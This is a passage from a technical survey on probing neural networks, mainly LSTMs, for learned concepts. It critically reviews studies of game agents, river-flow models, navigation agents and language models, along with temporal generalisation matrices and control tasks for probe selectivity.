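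The non-linear probe did significantly better than the linear one for 16 of the 39 concepts, and the difference was largest for dribbling. Liu and colleagues treat the other 23 as equally readable by both probes. That slightly overstates the evidence, because they compared the probes on only five random splits of the data, and a test with so few repetitions can miss small differences.

We can calculate concept coverage from these scores by counting a concept as captured if the probe reaches a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80. The linear probe then captures 8 of the 39 concepts (21%) from the raw observations and 20 (51%) from the LSTM state. Of those 20, 15 (38% of all concepts) also improve on the raw observations by at least 0.10. The non-linear probe captures 23 (59%). Moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the count of 20 to 18 or 23, so we shouldn't treat any of these percentages as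 a precise property of the network.

The scores may also be too high. Liu and colleagues drew 500,000 steps from 512 games and divided them at random into training and test sets. The games contained only about 750,000 steps, so nearly every test step has a close neighbour in the training set, often 30 milliseconds away. This leakage can raise all three scores, but it may help the probes on the LSTM state more if that state carries more detail about the particular game.

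Liu and colleagues also tested whether better players predict the game better. They fitted probes for future concepts to five players from one population, with skill ratings from 800 to 1,250, and to the three best players from each of four training methods. In both comparisons, the probes' predictions were more accurate for more skilled players. But stronger players also produce different games, which may simply be easier to predict, for instance because the players fall over less.

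To test what influences the players' decisions, Liu and colleagues moved the ball or another player to a random position and measured how much the network's choice of action changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, the first ratio had fallen below 5 and the second to 10, so the players had become much more sensitive to one another. But the experiment changes the network's input rather than its LSTM state, so it can't show whether the network uses the concepts that the probes read from that state.

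### Soil moisture and snow

A football player's network receives the positions needed to work out who is closest to the ball. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, looked instead for quantities that their network neither received nor had to output. They trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 catchments in Great Britain, each an area of land that drains to one point on a river. The network receives 21 fixed properties of a catchment, such as its terrain and soil type, and a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (how much water would escape into the air if the supply were unlimited). It predicts the flow on the last day of that year. The same rainfall produces more runoff when the ground is already wet, so an accurate forecast should require some record of how much water the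 ground holds.

The labels for soil moisture and snow came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset produced by running a model of the land surface on weather data. For each quantity, Lees and colleagues fitted an elastic-net regression to the 64 entries of the LSTM's cell state, using the same weights for every catchment. They scored each probe by the correlation over time between its output and the label, calculated separately for each catchment. The median correlation was 0.85 for the top 7 cm of soil, 0.90 and 0.89 for the next two layers, and 0.77 for the deepest one, from 1 to 2.9 metres. They suggest that moisture in the shallower layers is easier to read from the cell state because it is more closely related to river flow.

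They then refitted the probes on deliberately mismatched data. In one control, they paired the soil moisture in each catchment with the cell state from a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the data by 180 days. The appendix reports these medians, with slightly higher values for the original probes than in the main text:

| Soil layer | Correct catchment and day | Different catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
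|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A state from the wrong catchment still gives a correlation of about 0.7 because wet and dry periods often affect large parts of Britain at once. Some neighbouring catchments lie within the same grid cell of the dataset. After a shift of 180 days, a refitted probe can still learn that winter states go with dry summer soil, which probably accounts for much of the remaining correlation. Much of the original score therefore reflects seasonal and national weather. The evidence that the cell state tracks local conditions is that the right catchment's state gives a correlation 0.14 to 0.16 higher than the wrong one's.

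Neither control tests whether training produced this information. An untrained LSTM would also retain an imprecise record of recent rain, and a regression on the last few months of weather might predict soil moisture well. This concern is greater because the labels come from a model driven by weather data. Lees and colleagues report that the results hold for networks trained from different random starting weights, but they don't compare the trained networks with an untrained one or with the raw input. Their conclusion that the LSTM learned a physically realistic mapping is plausible but stronger than the probes can support.

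Correlation is also unaffected by errors in the overall level. The probe follows the rises and falls in soil moisture but predicts values around the British average, even for catchments that are always much wetter or drier. A linear probe with one intercept for all 669 catchments can be expected to do this. When Lees and colleagues gave the probe the identity of each state's catchment, most of the error disappeared. A small non-linear probe also reduced the error without this information, so they concluded that the state does contain the level, in a form that the linear probe can't extract. But the non-linear probe may instead have learned to recognise catchments from their fixed properties and memorised their averages. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on catchments it was not fitted to, which Lees and colleagues leave for future work.

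Snow was harder to find because only 33 catchments receive more than 5% of their precipitation as snow. When Lees and colleagues fitted the snow probe to all 669 catchments, every weight shrank to zero, which on its own would have suggested that the network did not represent snow. When they fitted it to the 33 snowy catchments, using the same network, the median correlation was 0.84.

The paper overstates what these correlations mean. It says that the snow probe explains 84% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.84 means that it explains about 71%. The abstract reports results with an R-squared above 0.8, but the squares of the median correlations for soil moisture in the main text are 0.72, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.59. The paper also describes 1998–2008 as the test period in the text on snow but as training data in a figure caption, so it is unclear whether the snow score comes from data the network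 was not trained on.

The labels are also uncertain. Lees and colleagues repeated the soil moisture test with satellite estimates and got a median correlation of 0.64. The median correlation between the satellite estimates and the ERA5-Land values for the top layer is only 0.50. A probe can't agree closely with both, so a lower score on one of them doesn't necessarily mean that the network tracks actual soil moisture poorly.

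### Collisions and maps

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an LSTM to steer a simulated robot to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, the network received only the location of the goal and the robot's position and heading relative to the start. The robot had no camera or touch sensor, so it couldn't detect a wall in advance. It still reached the goal in 95% of episodes in houses it had never entered, and it spent most of its time moving along walls.

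The network has no touch sensor, so it can only infer a collision from its movements. If it tried to move forward 25 cm and its position changed by less than that, it probably hit something. Wijmans and colleagues fitted a linear probe to $h$ and $c$ from all three LSTM layers (3,072 numbers) to predict whether the last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time on held-out data, and a probe on just ten of the numbers was right 96% of the time. They compare these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing, but always answering "no" may do much better than 50%, since turning on the spot should not cause a collision.

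The researchers also tried to recover a map of the house from the final $h$ and $c$. Unlike the tests above, this one used only a non-linear decoder, a network with many layers that produced a grid of places where the robot could and couldn't go. The researchers scored the grid only within 2.5 metres of places the robot had visited. In new houses, the average intersection over union with the true map was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained LSTM moved along the same path.

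This is a strong baseline because both networks received the same positions in the same order. The difference of 20 points shows that training changed what the state retains, or at least how easily a decoder can use it. But the state may not contain everything on the decoded map. When the robot had followed one wall, the decoder often predicted a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder also needs general knowledge of how houses are laid out. A decoder that received only the robot's path would have been another useful comparison. The path consists of places where the robot could go, so a decoder might still produce a fairly good map from a network that remembered only its route.

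The LSTM retains some parts of the route better than others. Wijmans and colleagues trained additional non-linear decoders to predict where the robot had been up to 256 steps earlier. The decoders made larger errors on excursions, in which the robot went off in some direction and came back. The researchers labelled 216 episodes by hand and found excursions in 62% of them, with an average length of about 100 steps. They concluded that the network mainly keeps information relevant to reaching the goal.

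In another experiment, they copied the final $h$ and $c$ into a second network of the same design, which they had trained separately to navigate with such a memory. The second network then had to make the same journey from the beginning. It took far more direct routes than the first, with a path efficiency of 85% compared with 63%. (This score compares the shortest possible route with the route taken, and is zero for failed attempts.) But the second network skipped the 5% of episodes in which the first had failed, so it is fairer to compare it with second networks that skipped the same episodes and started with either a blank memory or one from an untrained LSTM. Path efficiency was 13 points higher with the trained memory than with either of these. The trained memory was just as useful for the journey back from the goal to the start.

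The copied memory therefore contains information that a network can use to navigate. But the second network was trained to use that information, so it works like a very powerful probe, and we can't infer that the first network uses the information in the same way. A separate experiment tested the first network directly by limiting how many past steps its memory could include. The network almost always failed with only one step, and its performance kept improving up to about 1,000 steps. It therefore uses information from long ago, but the results don't show whether that information is a map.

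### Recent studies and how the evidence compares

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tests only two concepts, but its design rules out the possibility that the probe is just reading the concept from the current input, which is hard to exclude in the larger sweeps. Two agents with GRU networks exchange messages. Each has a private state that takes one of three values and appears in its input only at the first step. In each of ten training runs, a linear probe could read an agent's own state with 100% accuracy at all ten steps. The network must therefore have carried the information forward, though an untrained GRU might also do this for a while.

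Probing for the other agent's state is more informative because the network can learn that state only through messages. The probe's accuracy was 33% at the first step, the same as guessing, and 99.9% after two rounds of messages. From this rise, we can tell when the network acquired the information and where it came from.

Other recent work on recurrent networks also tends to focus closely on a particular task, as in the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues and the work on drone-steering LSTMs, both discussed earlier. Researchers have looked in language LSTMs for grammatical concepts, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

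The four larger studies differ most in what they compare their scores with and in how far they test use:

| Study | Concepts | Main comparison | Was use tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | 200 yes-or-no concepts from 40 questions about the game | A weaker trained network of a different design, and an untrained network | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 44 yes-or-no concepts about the present | Raw observations from five steps | Only for the input, by moving the ball and players |
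| Lees and colleagues | Soil moisture at four depths, and snow depth | States from other catchments or shifted in time | No |
| Wijmans and colleagues | Collisions, maps and past positions | For maps, an untrained network on the same path | For the memory as a whole, by copying or shortening it |

None of these studies changes one probed concept in the hidden state while leaving the rest unchanged, so they can't show whether a particular concept affects the network's output. We also can't use their scores to rank the networks, since an AUROC of 91%, a balanced accuracy of 0.88, a correlation of 0.90 and an intersection over union of 32.5% measure different things.

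In several cases, the most readable concepts were ones that plausibly help with the task. Flag status became readable before the teammate's situation, shallow soil moisture was easier to recover than deep moisture, and in the football network, the agent's own falls were easier to recover than those of others. But the researchers mostly proposed this explanation after seeing the scores, and a concept can be useful for a task without appearing in every network that performs it well. When Wijmans and colleagues gave their robot a depth camera in addition to its position sensor, they found no conclusive evidence of a map in the LSTM's memory. They suspect that a network with depth images has easier ways to get around obstacles.

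## In which layer, unit and time step does a concept sit?

A concept has a score at each layer, unit and time step. The highest score shows where a probe reads the concept best, once we have allowed for luck in picking the best site. It doesn't show where the network computes the concept, how long it keeps it, or how many units hold it. Much of the evidence on these points comes from one LSTM language model, which two groups of researchers examined for the same concept, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

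Gulordava and colleagues trained this model on Wikipedia to predict the next word, without specific training in grammar. It has two layers of 650 units each. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "car" an attractor, because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. The model passes the test on a sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

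### Testing a probe at other time steps

Suppose we fit a separate probe at every step between the subject and the verb, and all of them read the number well. The network might be storing the number in the same way throughout, or in a different way at each step. To find out, we can test each probe on the states from all the other steps too. The scores form a temporal generalisation matrix, a method that the neuroscientists King and Dehaene described in 2014 for brain recordings:

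$$M_{t,t'} = \text{score, on the states } h_{t'}\text{, of the probe fitted to the states } h_t$$

The diagonal, where $t = t'$, contains the ordinary probe scores. The label for subject number stays the same throughout the sentence, but if a concept changes over time, the researcher has to decide whether the label belongs to step $t'$ or to a fixed event.

A state with two units shows how a concept can be perfectly readable at every step while its code keeps changing. Suppose the state starts at (1, 0) if the concept is true and at (−1, 0) if it is false, and each step turns it by 90 degrees. The true state then moves to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the false state is always opposite. If the two cases are equally common, linear probes have these accuracies:

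| Fitted at | Tested at step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Step 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Step 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Step 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the state didn't change over time, every cell would be 100%. In general, a square of high scores indicates a stable code, and high scores on the diagonal alone indicate a changing one. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* interprets matrices from brain recordings this way. A matrix can also fit neither pattern. In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, also about brain recordings, probes trained at either of two early peaks didn't work at the other, but there was some evidence that the first peak's code reappeared later.

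We can also measure stability. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* compares how long a typical probe stays above chance with how long accuracy on the diagonal does. If a concept is readable for 20 steps but each probe works for only four, the code is changing.

A score away from the diagonal can also be low even if the concept's direction hasn't changed. Suppose a concept always adds 0.2 to one cell, but the cell's value rises by 0.5 in every sequence between two steps. A probe fitted at the earlier step will classify every case at the later step as positive and be right half the time. Its AUROC can still be perfect, because the true cases still rank above the false ones. Both accuracy and AUROC are therefore worth calculating. As with ordinary probes, every entry in the matrix should be tested on whole sequences held out from training.

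### Where the number goes wrong

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, first fitted ordinary probes to all the steps together. They used 1,000 sentences with five words between the subject and the verb, and labelled every state with the number of the main verb. They fitted ten probes, one for each of the two states and three gates in each layer. They then tested these probes separately on sentences where the model preferred the right verb and sentences where it preferred the wrong one:

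| Activations | First layer, right verb | First layer, wrong verb | Second layer, right verb | Second layer, wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output state $h$ | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Cell state $c$ | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Probes did better on the second layer than on the first, and better on the two states than on the gates. Each test set had only 50 to 100 sentences, so a difference of one or two points doesn't mean much. These figures are averages over time. The probes did best around the subject and the verb, where the word just read shows grammatical number, and worse in between.

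Giulianelli and colleagues built temporal generalisation matrices for the second layer's cell state to examine the steps in between. In their sentences, the subject is at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the model chose the right verb, the probes trained on steps 1 to 5 also worked on each other's steps, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The probes from steps 0 and 6 transferred poorly. The probe from step 4 worked best across all the steps. The researchers concluded that the network uses a short-lived code around the subject and a more stable one to carry the number forward.

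When the model chose the wrong verb, the probe's accuracy was already lower at the first two steps, before the attractor had appeared. After the attractor, at steps 4 and 5, it fell below 50%. This suggests that the probe was systematically reading the number of the attractor, which is always the opposite of the subject's. Giulianelli and colleagues write that the hidden states at these steps no longer contain any information about the number, but in that case the probe should be right about half the time.

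The low scores just before the verb also partly result from how the researchers chose the sentences. The model's output layer computes the probability of each verb form from a weighted sum of $h$. If we select only sentences where this sum favours the wrong number, a linear probe on $h$ will probably favour it too. The lower accuracy at the subject is more informative, because the subject comes several steps before the mistake.

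### Correcting the state

If the error starts at the subject, correcting the state there should improve the network's prediction of the verb. Giulianelli and colleagues paused the network just after it processed the subject, used probes on $h$ and $c$ in both layers to predict the verb's number, and adjusted the states to bring each probe's prediction closer to the correct answer. Then they let the network process the rest of the sentence as usual.

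The change follows the gradient of the probe's error. For a logistic probe with the usual loss, predicted probability $p$ and correct label $y$, it is

$$h' = h - \eta\,(p-y)\,w$$

This is like a training step, except that it changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. The two-unit probe from the second section, with $w = (2, -1)$ and a bias of −0.5, gives the state (0.8, −0.3) a probability of 0.80. If the concept is false, a step with $\eta = 0.5$, the value Giulianelli and colleagues used, moves the state to about (0.0, 0.1) and lowers the probability to 0.35.

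The correction raised the model's accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions of them, which keep the grammar but replace the words at random. The test contains only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain is three more correct answers and could easily be luck. The second gain, 18 more correct answers out of 369, is harder to dismiss as luck, although the 369 are variants of the same 41 sentences.

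In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the uncorrected model scored the incorrect "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". The correction barely changed the score for "suggests" but lowered the score for "suggest" below it. It had little effect on the model's predictions for the other words.

Probes at later steps also predicted the number more accurately than before, and in some cases the improvement grew over time. Accuracy improved even in the gates, which the researchers hadn't altered directly. Giulianelli and colleagues take this as evidence that the probes found features the network uses. They don't report the effect of an equally large change in a random direction, which would have made the case stronger. The correction also requires knowing the right answer, so it tests the representation but can't by itself fix a model's grammar in practice.

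### Two units for long distances

A probe on a whole layer can't show whether grammatical number sits in two units or in 600. A code is local if one or a few units carry the concept, and distributed if many units each carry a little of it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues looked for a local code by setting the same model's units to zero, one at a time, and testing its grammar again each time. They wrote templates for several types of sentence and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

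Two units stood out, both in the second layer. The researchers numbered them 776 and 988. A dash in this table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets the guy | 100% | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
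| The boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Without the relevant unit, the model does little better than guessing on sentences with an attractor. No other unit has such a consistent effect on these harder sentences. Lakretz and colleagues report that their main findings also held in models with different settings and random starting weights.

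The effect of removing a unit depended on the test sentences. On a mixed set of sentences from Wikipedia, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect. A search based on natural text might have missed unit 988.

Each of these units works much like the bracket cell in the first section. It stores a new value at a subject of the right number and keeps its input gate mostly shut until the verb, so an attractor can't overwrite the value. The gate closes one step after the subject, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. Each unit's output weights push singular and plural verbs in opposite directions.

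To find what controls these gates, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts how deeply each word is nested in the grammar of its sentence. Word position alone predicts depth fairly well, so they sampled sentences to remove this correlation. The probe reached an R-squared of 0.85, and a small group of units had unusually large weights. But large weights are weak evidence when units are correlated, so the researchers also set the whole group to zero. In most of the tests with an intervening noun, this reduced accuracy significantly more than removing random groups of the same size.

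Unit 1150 in this group stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when other verbs come between them, and then drops abruptly. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units are unusually positive, and those to their input gates unusually negative. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their values and ignore new ones. These connections help explain how the network stores a concept, which a probe score can't do.

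### Many units for short distances

Removing either long-distance number unit did no noticeable harm in short sentences, so the number must also be stored elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues fitted a probe to all the other units at the subject and tested it at every later step, as in one row of a temporal generalisation matrix. The probe worked well for several steps, but around the attractor its AUROC fell to zero, meaning it ranked the sentences in exactly the wrong order. These other units encode the number of the most recent noun. The subject's number stayed readable from the two long-distance units throughout.

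The researchers identified ten second-layer units that behave this way and affect the choice of verb. Removing all ten at once did lower accuracy in the short sentences, significantly more than removing ten random units. We therefore can't conclude from single removals that a unit is irrelevant. If two units hold the same information, removing one may have no effect because the network still has the other. Testing all pairs would reveal such cases, but for 1,300 units it would require 844,350 removals, each with a new run through the test sentences.

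The long-distance code is plausibly so local because the LSTM's gates act on each entry of the cell state separately, so a network can protect one entry while it overwrites the rest. If the number were spread across hundreds of entries that also held details of the latest word, the gates couldn't easily preserve one and update the other. This may also be relevant to the Capture the Flag network, which came to use a single neuron to store whether a teammate had the flag.

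The two codes also suggest another explanation for the failed sentences in Giulianelli and colleagues' study. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-distance units nearly always hold the correct number, even when the model chooses the wrong verb, and they suspect that the short-distance units interfere. Their observation was informal and made on different sentences, but if it also holds for the failed sentences, the state still contained the correct number when the layer-wide probe's accuracy fell below 50%. Probing only units 776 and 988 on those sentences would show whether it did.

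*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) offers similar evidence from Basque. It examines a bidirectional LSTM that predicts missing word endings. Even when the model predicted the wrong ending, non-linear probes could recover much of the grammatical information needed for the right one.

### Choosing a layer

In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method that automatically chooses a layer based on how informative its activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They tested the method on several networks and datasets.

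It makes sense to use two criteria, information and regularity. In a network without recurrence, a later layer can't contain more information about a concept than the input does (the data-processing inequality), so information alone would never be a reason to choose a later layer over the input. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the interpretation of their sweep over AlphaZero's layers. Regularity accounts for how easily a simple probe can use the information.

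The layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the layer that produced it. Suppose a concept's AUROC is 0.60, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 in four successive layers. The fourth layer has the best score, but most of the improvement came in the second, and the later layers mainly passed the result along. Recurrent networks also carry information forward through time, so the best-scoring time step can come long after the step at which the network computed the concept.

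### When the direction settles

Two papers from 2026 look at how a concept changes from layer to layer in transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, and passes the sum on. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracks the direction of a concept in this vector. At each layer $l$, he averages the activations for about 250 sentences that express the concept and for 250 matching sentences that don't. The direction $u^{(l)}$ points from the second average to the first, scaled to a length of 1. The amount of rotation between neighbouring layers is

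$$\omega(l) = 1 - \bigl|u^{(l)} \cdot u^{(l-1)}\bigr|$$

This value is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if the new direction is at right angles to the old one. Henry also measures how well each layer separates the two groups of sentences, using the distance between their averages relative to the spread within them. He divides the network into regions, each around a peak in this separation, with boundaries at the low points between peaks. He calls the direction at the last layer of a region the settled direction and the next layer the handoff layer. If the region runs to the end of the network, its last layer is also the handoff layer.

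Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the directions at the start and end of a region had an average cosine similarity of only 0.285. Two estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the sentences typically agreed at 0.970, so sampling noise explains little of the change. But Henry measured this agreement at the peak, and the direction at the start of a region is probably noisier.

To find out which layers give better directions, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations and measured how well the last layer still separated the two groups. Removing it at the handoff layers reduced the separation more than removing it at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But the handoff layers are never earlier than the peaks, and a later removal leaves the network fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When he compared the handoff layers with other layers at a similar depth,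 removal at the handoff layers reduced the separation more in only 263 cases (53%), about what chance would produce. He concludes that the advantage comes from depth. The method therefore provides good evidence that concept directions rotate, but not that the handoff layer is especially good for reading them. The formula that picks this layer uses only the boundaries of the separation curve, not the rotation.

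### When the score rises fastest

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, look for the layer where a concept's probe score increases most. With $\bar\theta$ for the probe's direction and $x_l$ for the residual stream at layer $l$, the score is $\bar\theta^\top x_l$. They average it over examples where the concept is present and define the "belief point" as the layer with the largest increase over the one before:

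$$L_b = \arg\max_l \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\bigl[\bar\theta^\top x_l\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\bigl[\bar\theta^\top x_{l-1}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

They distinguish the belief point from the layer where the probe is most accurate. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, it was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness.

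The steepest rise need not be where a concept first appears. Palit and colleagues broke Gemma's calculations down into simpler features and found that two features from the first layer, which respond to insults and slurs, already account for much of the toxicity score. The jump at layer 22 may amplify something the model detected much earlier. The definition also leaves out examples where the concept is absent. If their scores rise by the same amount, the probe is no better at telling them apart from examples where the concept is present. The score along a fixed direction may also jump when an existing representation rotates towards that direction.

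The same study shows that the features that contribute to a probe score can differ from those that contribute to the model's next word. Removing features that contributed only to Gemma's toxicity score lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the predicted next word. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every case and barely affected the score. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where removing the probe-specific features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

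### Applying these measures to recurrent states

Neither paper tests a recurrent network, so their results don't show whether these measures would identify a meaningful layer or step in an LSTM. Henry's rotation measure can't compare the layers of a stacked LSTM directly, because the tenth unit of the first layer has no particular connection to the tenth unit of the second. The cosine between the two layers' concept directions is therefore meaningless. A transformer doesn't have this problem because all its layers write to the same residual stream, so an entry in the vector keeps its position from one layer to the next.

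Within one LSTM layer, however, each entry of the state vector belongs to the same unit at every step, so we could calculate $u_t$ at each step and compare it with $u_{t-1}$. The cell state is the more natural choice because, when its forget gates are open, each step adds to the existing vector, much as in a residual stream. The output state also depends on the output gate, so its concept direction can rotate while the cell's contents stay the same. A temporal generalisation matrix already provides similar information for all pairs of steps.

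The steepest rise is also easy to calculate over time, preferably using the difference between the scores for true and false cases. But it would be harder to interpret than across a transformer's layers, because those layers process a fixed input, whereas a recurrent network receives new input at every step. If the score for "plural subject" jumps at the word "boys", the jump may show only that the network has read the word.

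The Sokoban network from the first section would be a good place to try both measures. It updates its layers three times per move while the board stays the same, so if a concept becomes easier to read between those updates, the network's own calculations must be the cause.

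## When does a probe succeed although the network has not learned the concept?

A linear probe can identify a word's part of speech 96% of the time from the hidden states of an LSTM with random weights, which has learned nothing. High scores can come from the probe's own training, from the input, from the way recurrence mixes inputs, or from another property that usually accompanies the concept. To rule these out, researchers repeat the test under conditions where the network's training can't have helped, and compare the scores. Each comparison tests only one explanation, so a study usually needs several.

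### When the probe learns the task

Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. If a probe can tell from the hidden state which word the network has just read, it can memorise that word's usual tag, even if the network represents nothing about grammar. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that giving each word its most frequent tag is right 89.9% of the time.

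In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeps it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "the" as a number. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real concept minus its accuracy on the control task.

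They tested probes on ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, using newspaper sentences that linguists had labelled with 45 tags. These are the results for the first layer:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
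| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the non-linear probe beats the linear one by only 0.1 points on real tags but by 21.6 points on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise almost any tag for each word could have learned the real tags in the same way. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right. It has 1,024 inputs and 45 outputs, one per tag, so it has about 46,000 weights available for memorising tags.

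Restricting the probes barely reduced their accuracy on the real task. A rank of 10 means that the linear probe computes all 45 scores from ten weighted sums of the activations. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also improved selectivity at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the probe during training, was the most popular restriction at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of the non-linear probes on this task.

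The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The non-linear probe often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe usually got such cases right. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the non-linear probe detects the plural ending and the name separately, then combines them itself.

Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's two layers differently. The table shows the linear probe on both layers and on an untrained LSTM that reads ELMo's word vectors. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control scores:

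| States | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points more accurate, but the second is 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may rely more on memorised tags because words are easier to identify from it. However, the reversal comes almost entirely from the second layer's lower accuracy on the control task. A layer that retained less information about word identity would also gain selectivity, even if it represented parts of speech no better. Selectivity therefore casts doubt on the ranking by accuracy, but it doesn't show that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

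*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task, where labels are random, comes only from the probe. The random tag depends on the word, and the hidden state contains information about the word, so the control score partly reflects the state. The paper's own method, which prompts a language model for the tag, scored 74.5% on the control task. By that measure it would have been the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

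High selectivity doesn't show that training produced the concept either. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property. But a probe on the untrained LSTM has a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 4.5 for the large non-linear probe on ELMo's trained first layer.

### What should a control task randomise?

A control task needs a recurring feature for the probe to memorise. In text this feature is the word, but game situations have no such standard unit, so the researcher has to work out which feature a probe might use as a shortcut. If a game reuses a few maps, for instance, a probe could recognise the map and memorise how often the concept holds there. A suitable control would assign each map a random label and keep it for every episode on that map.

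A probe can also use the time step as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore assigns a random label to each position, so that a probe can predict the labels only by detecting the position.

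*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead gives each sequence the full label series from another sequence. The probe can then exploit only what the labels have in common at each position. On three tasks, the control probes scored about 50%, 24% and 18%, which is what position alone can achieve, while the real probes scored between 94% and 100%.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex for concepts such as the "bridge", a pattern of two pieces that the opponent can't disconnect. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way, ran the network on the rearranged boards, and trained a second probe to predict the original labels. These boards contain the same information but have no meaning in Hex. This control is more informative about the network than about the probe's capacity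 to memorise. Its low scores could also be partly due to the network handling such strange boards badly.

A control task can also be impossible to solve, which inflates selectivity. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probe language models for concepts such as ambition and envy. As a control, they randomise the training labels and test the probe on the real ones. But any probe should score about 50% on this test, however much it can memorise, because random training labels contain no information about the real ones. The test can reveal errors in the code or leaks in the data, but to measure memorisation, a control task has to use the same random rule in training and testing.

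*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity during the training of two language models and found both extremes. For labels attached to short word sequences, no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets, so the control probes could not rely on memorized labels. Their R-squared was negative, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. For two grammatical concepts that depend more on context than on the word itself, the control task was easier than the real one, and selectivity was negative at every stage of training. It still rose steadily, and a rule requiring positive selectivity would have missed this increase.

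The control scores in that study barely changed during training, so for many concepts the selectivity curve was just the accuracy curve shifted down. If the same is true of a recurrent network, selectivity adds little to a comparison of its saved versions, although it still helps in comparing probes or layers.

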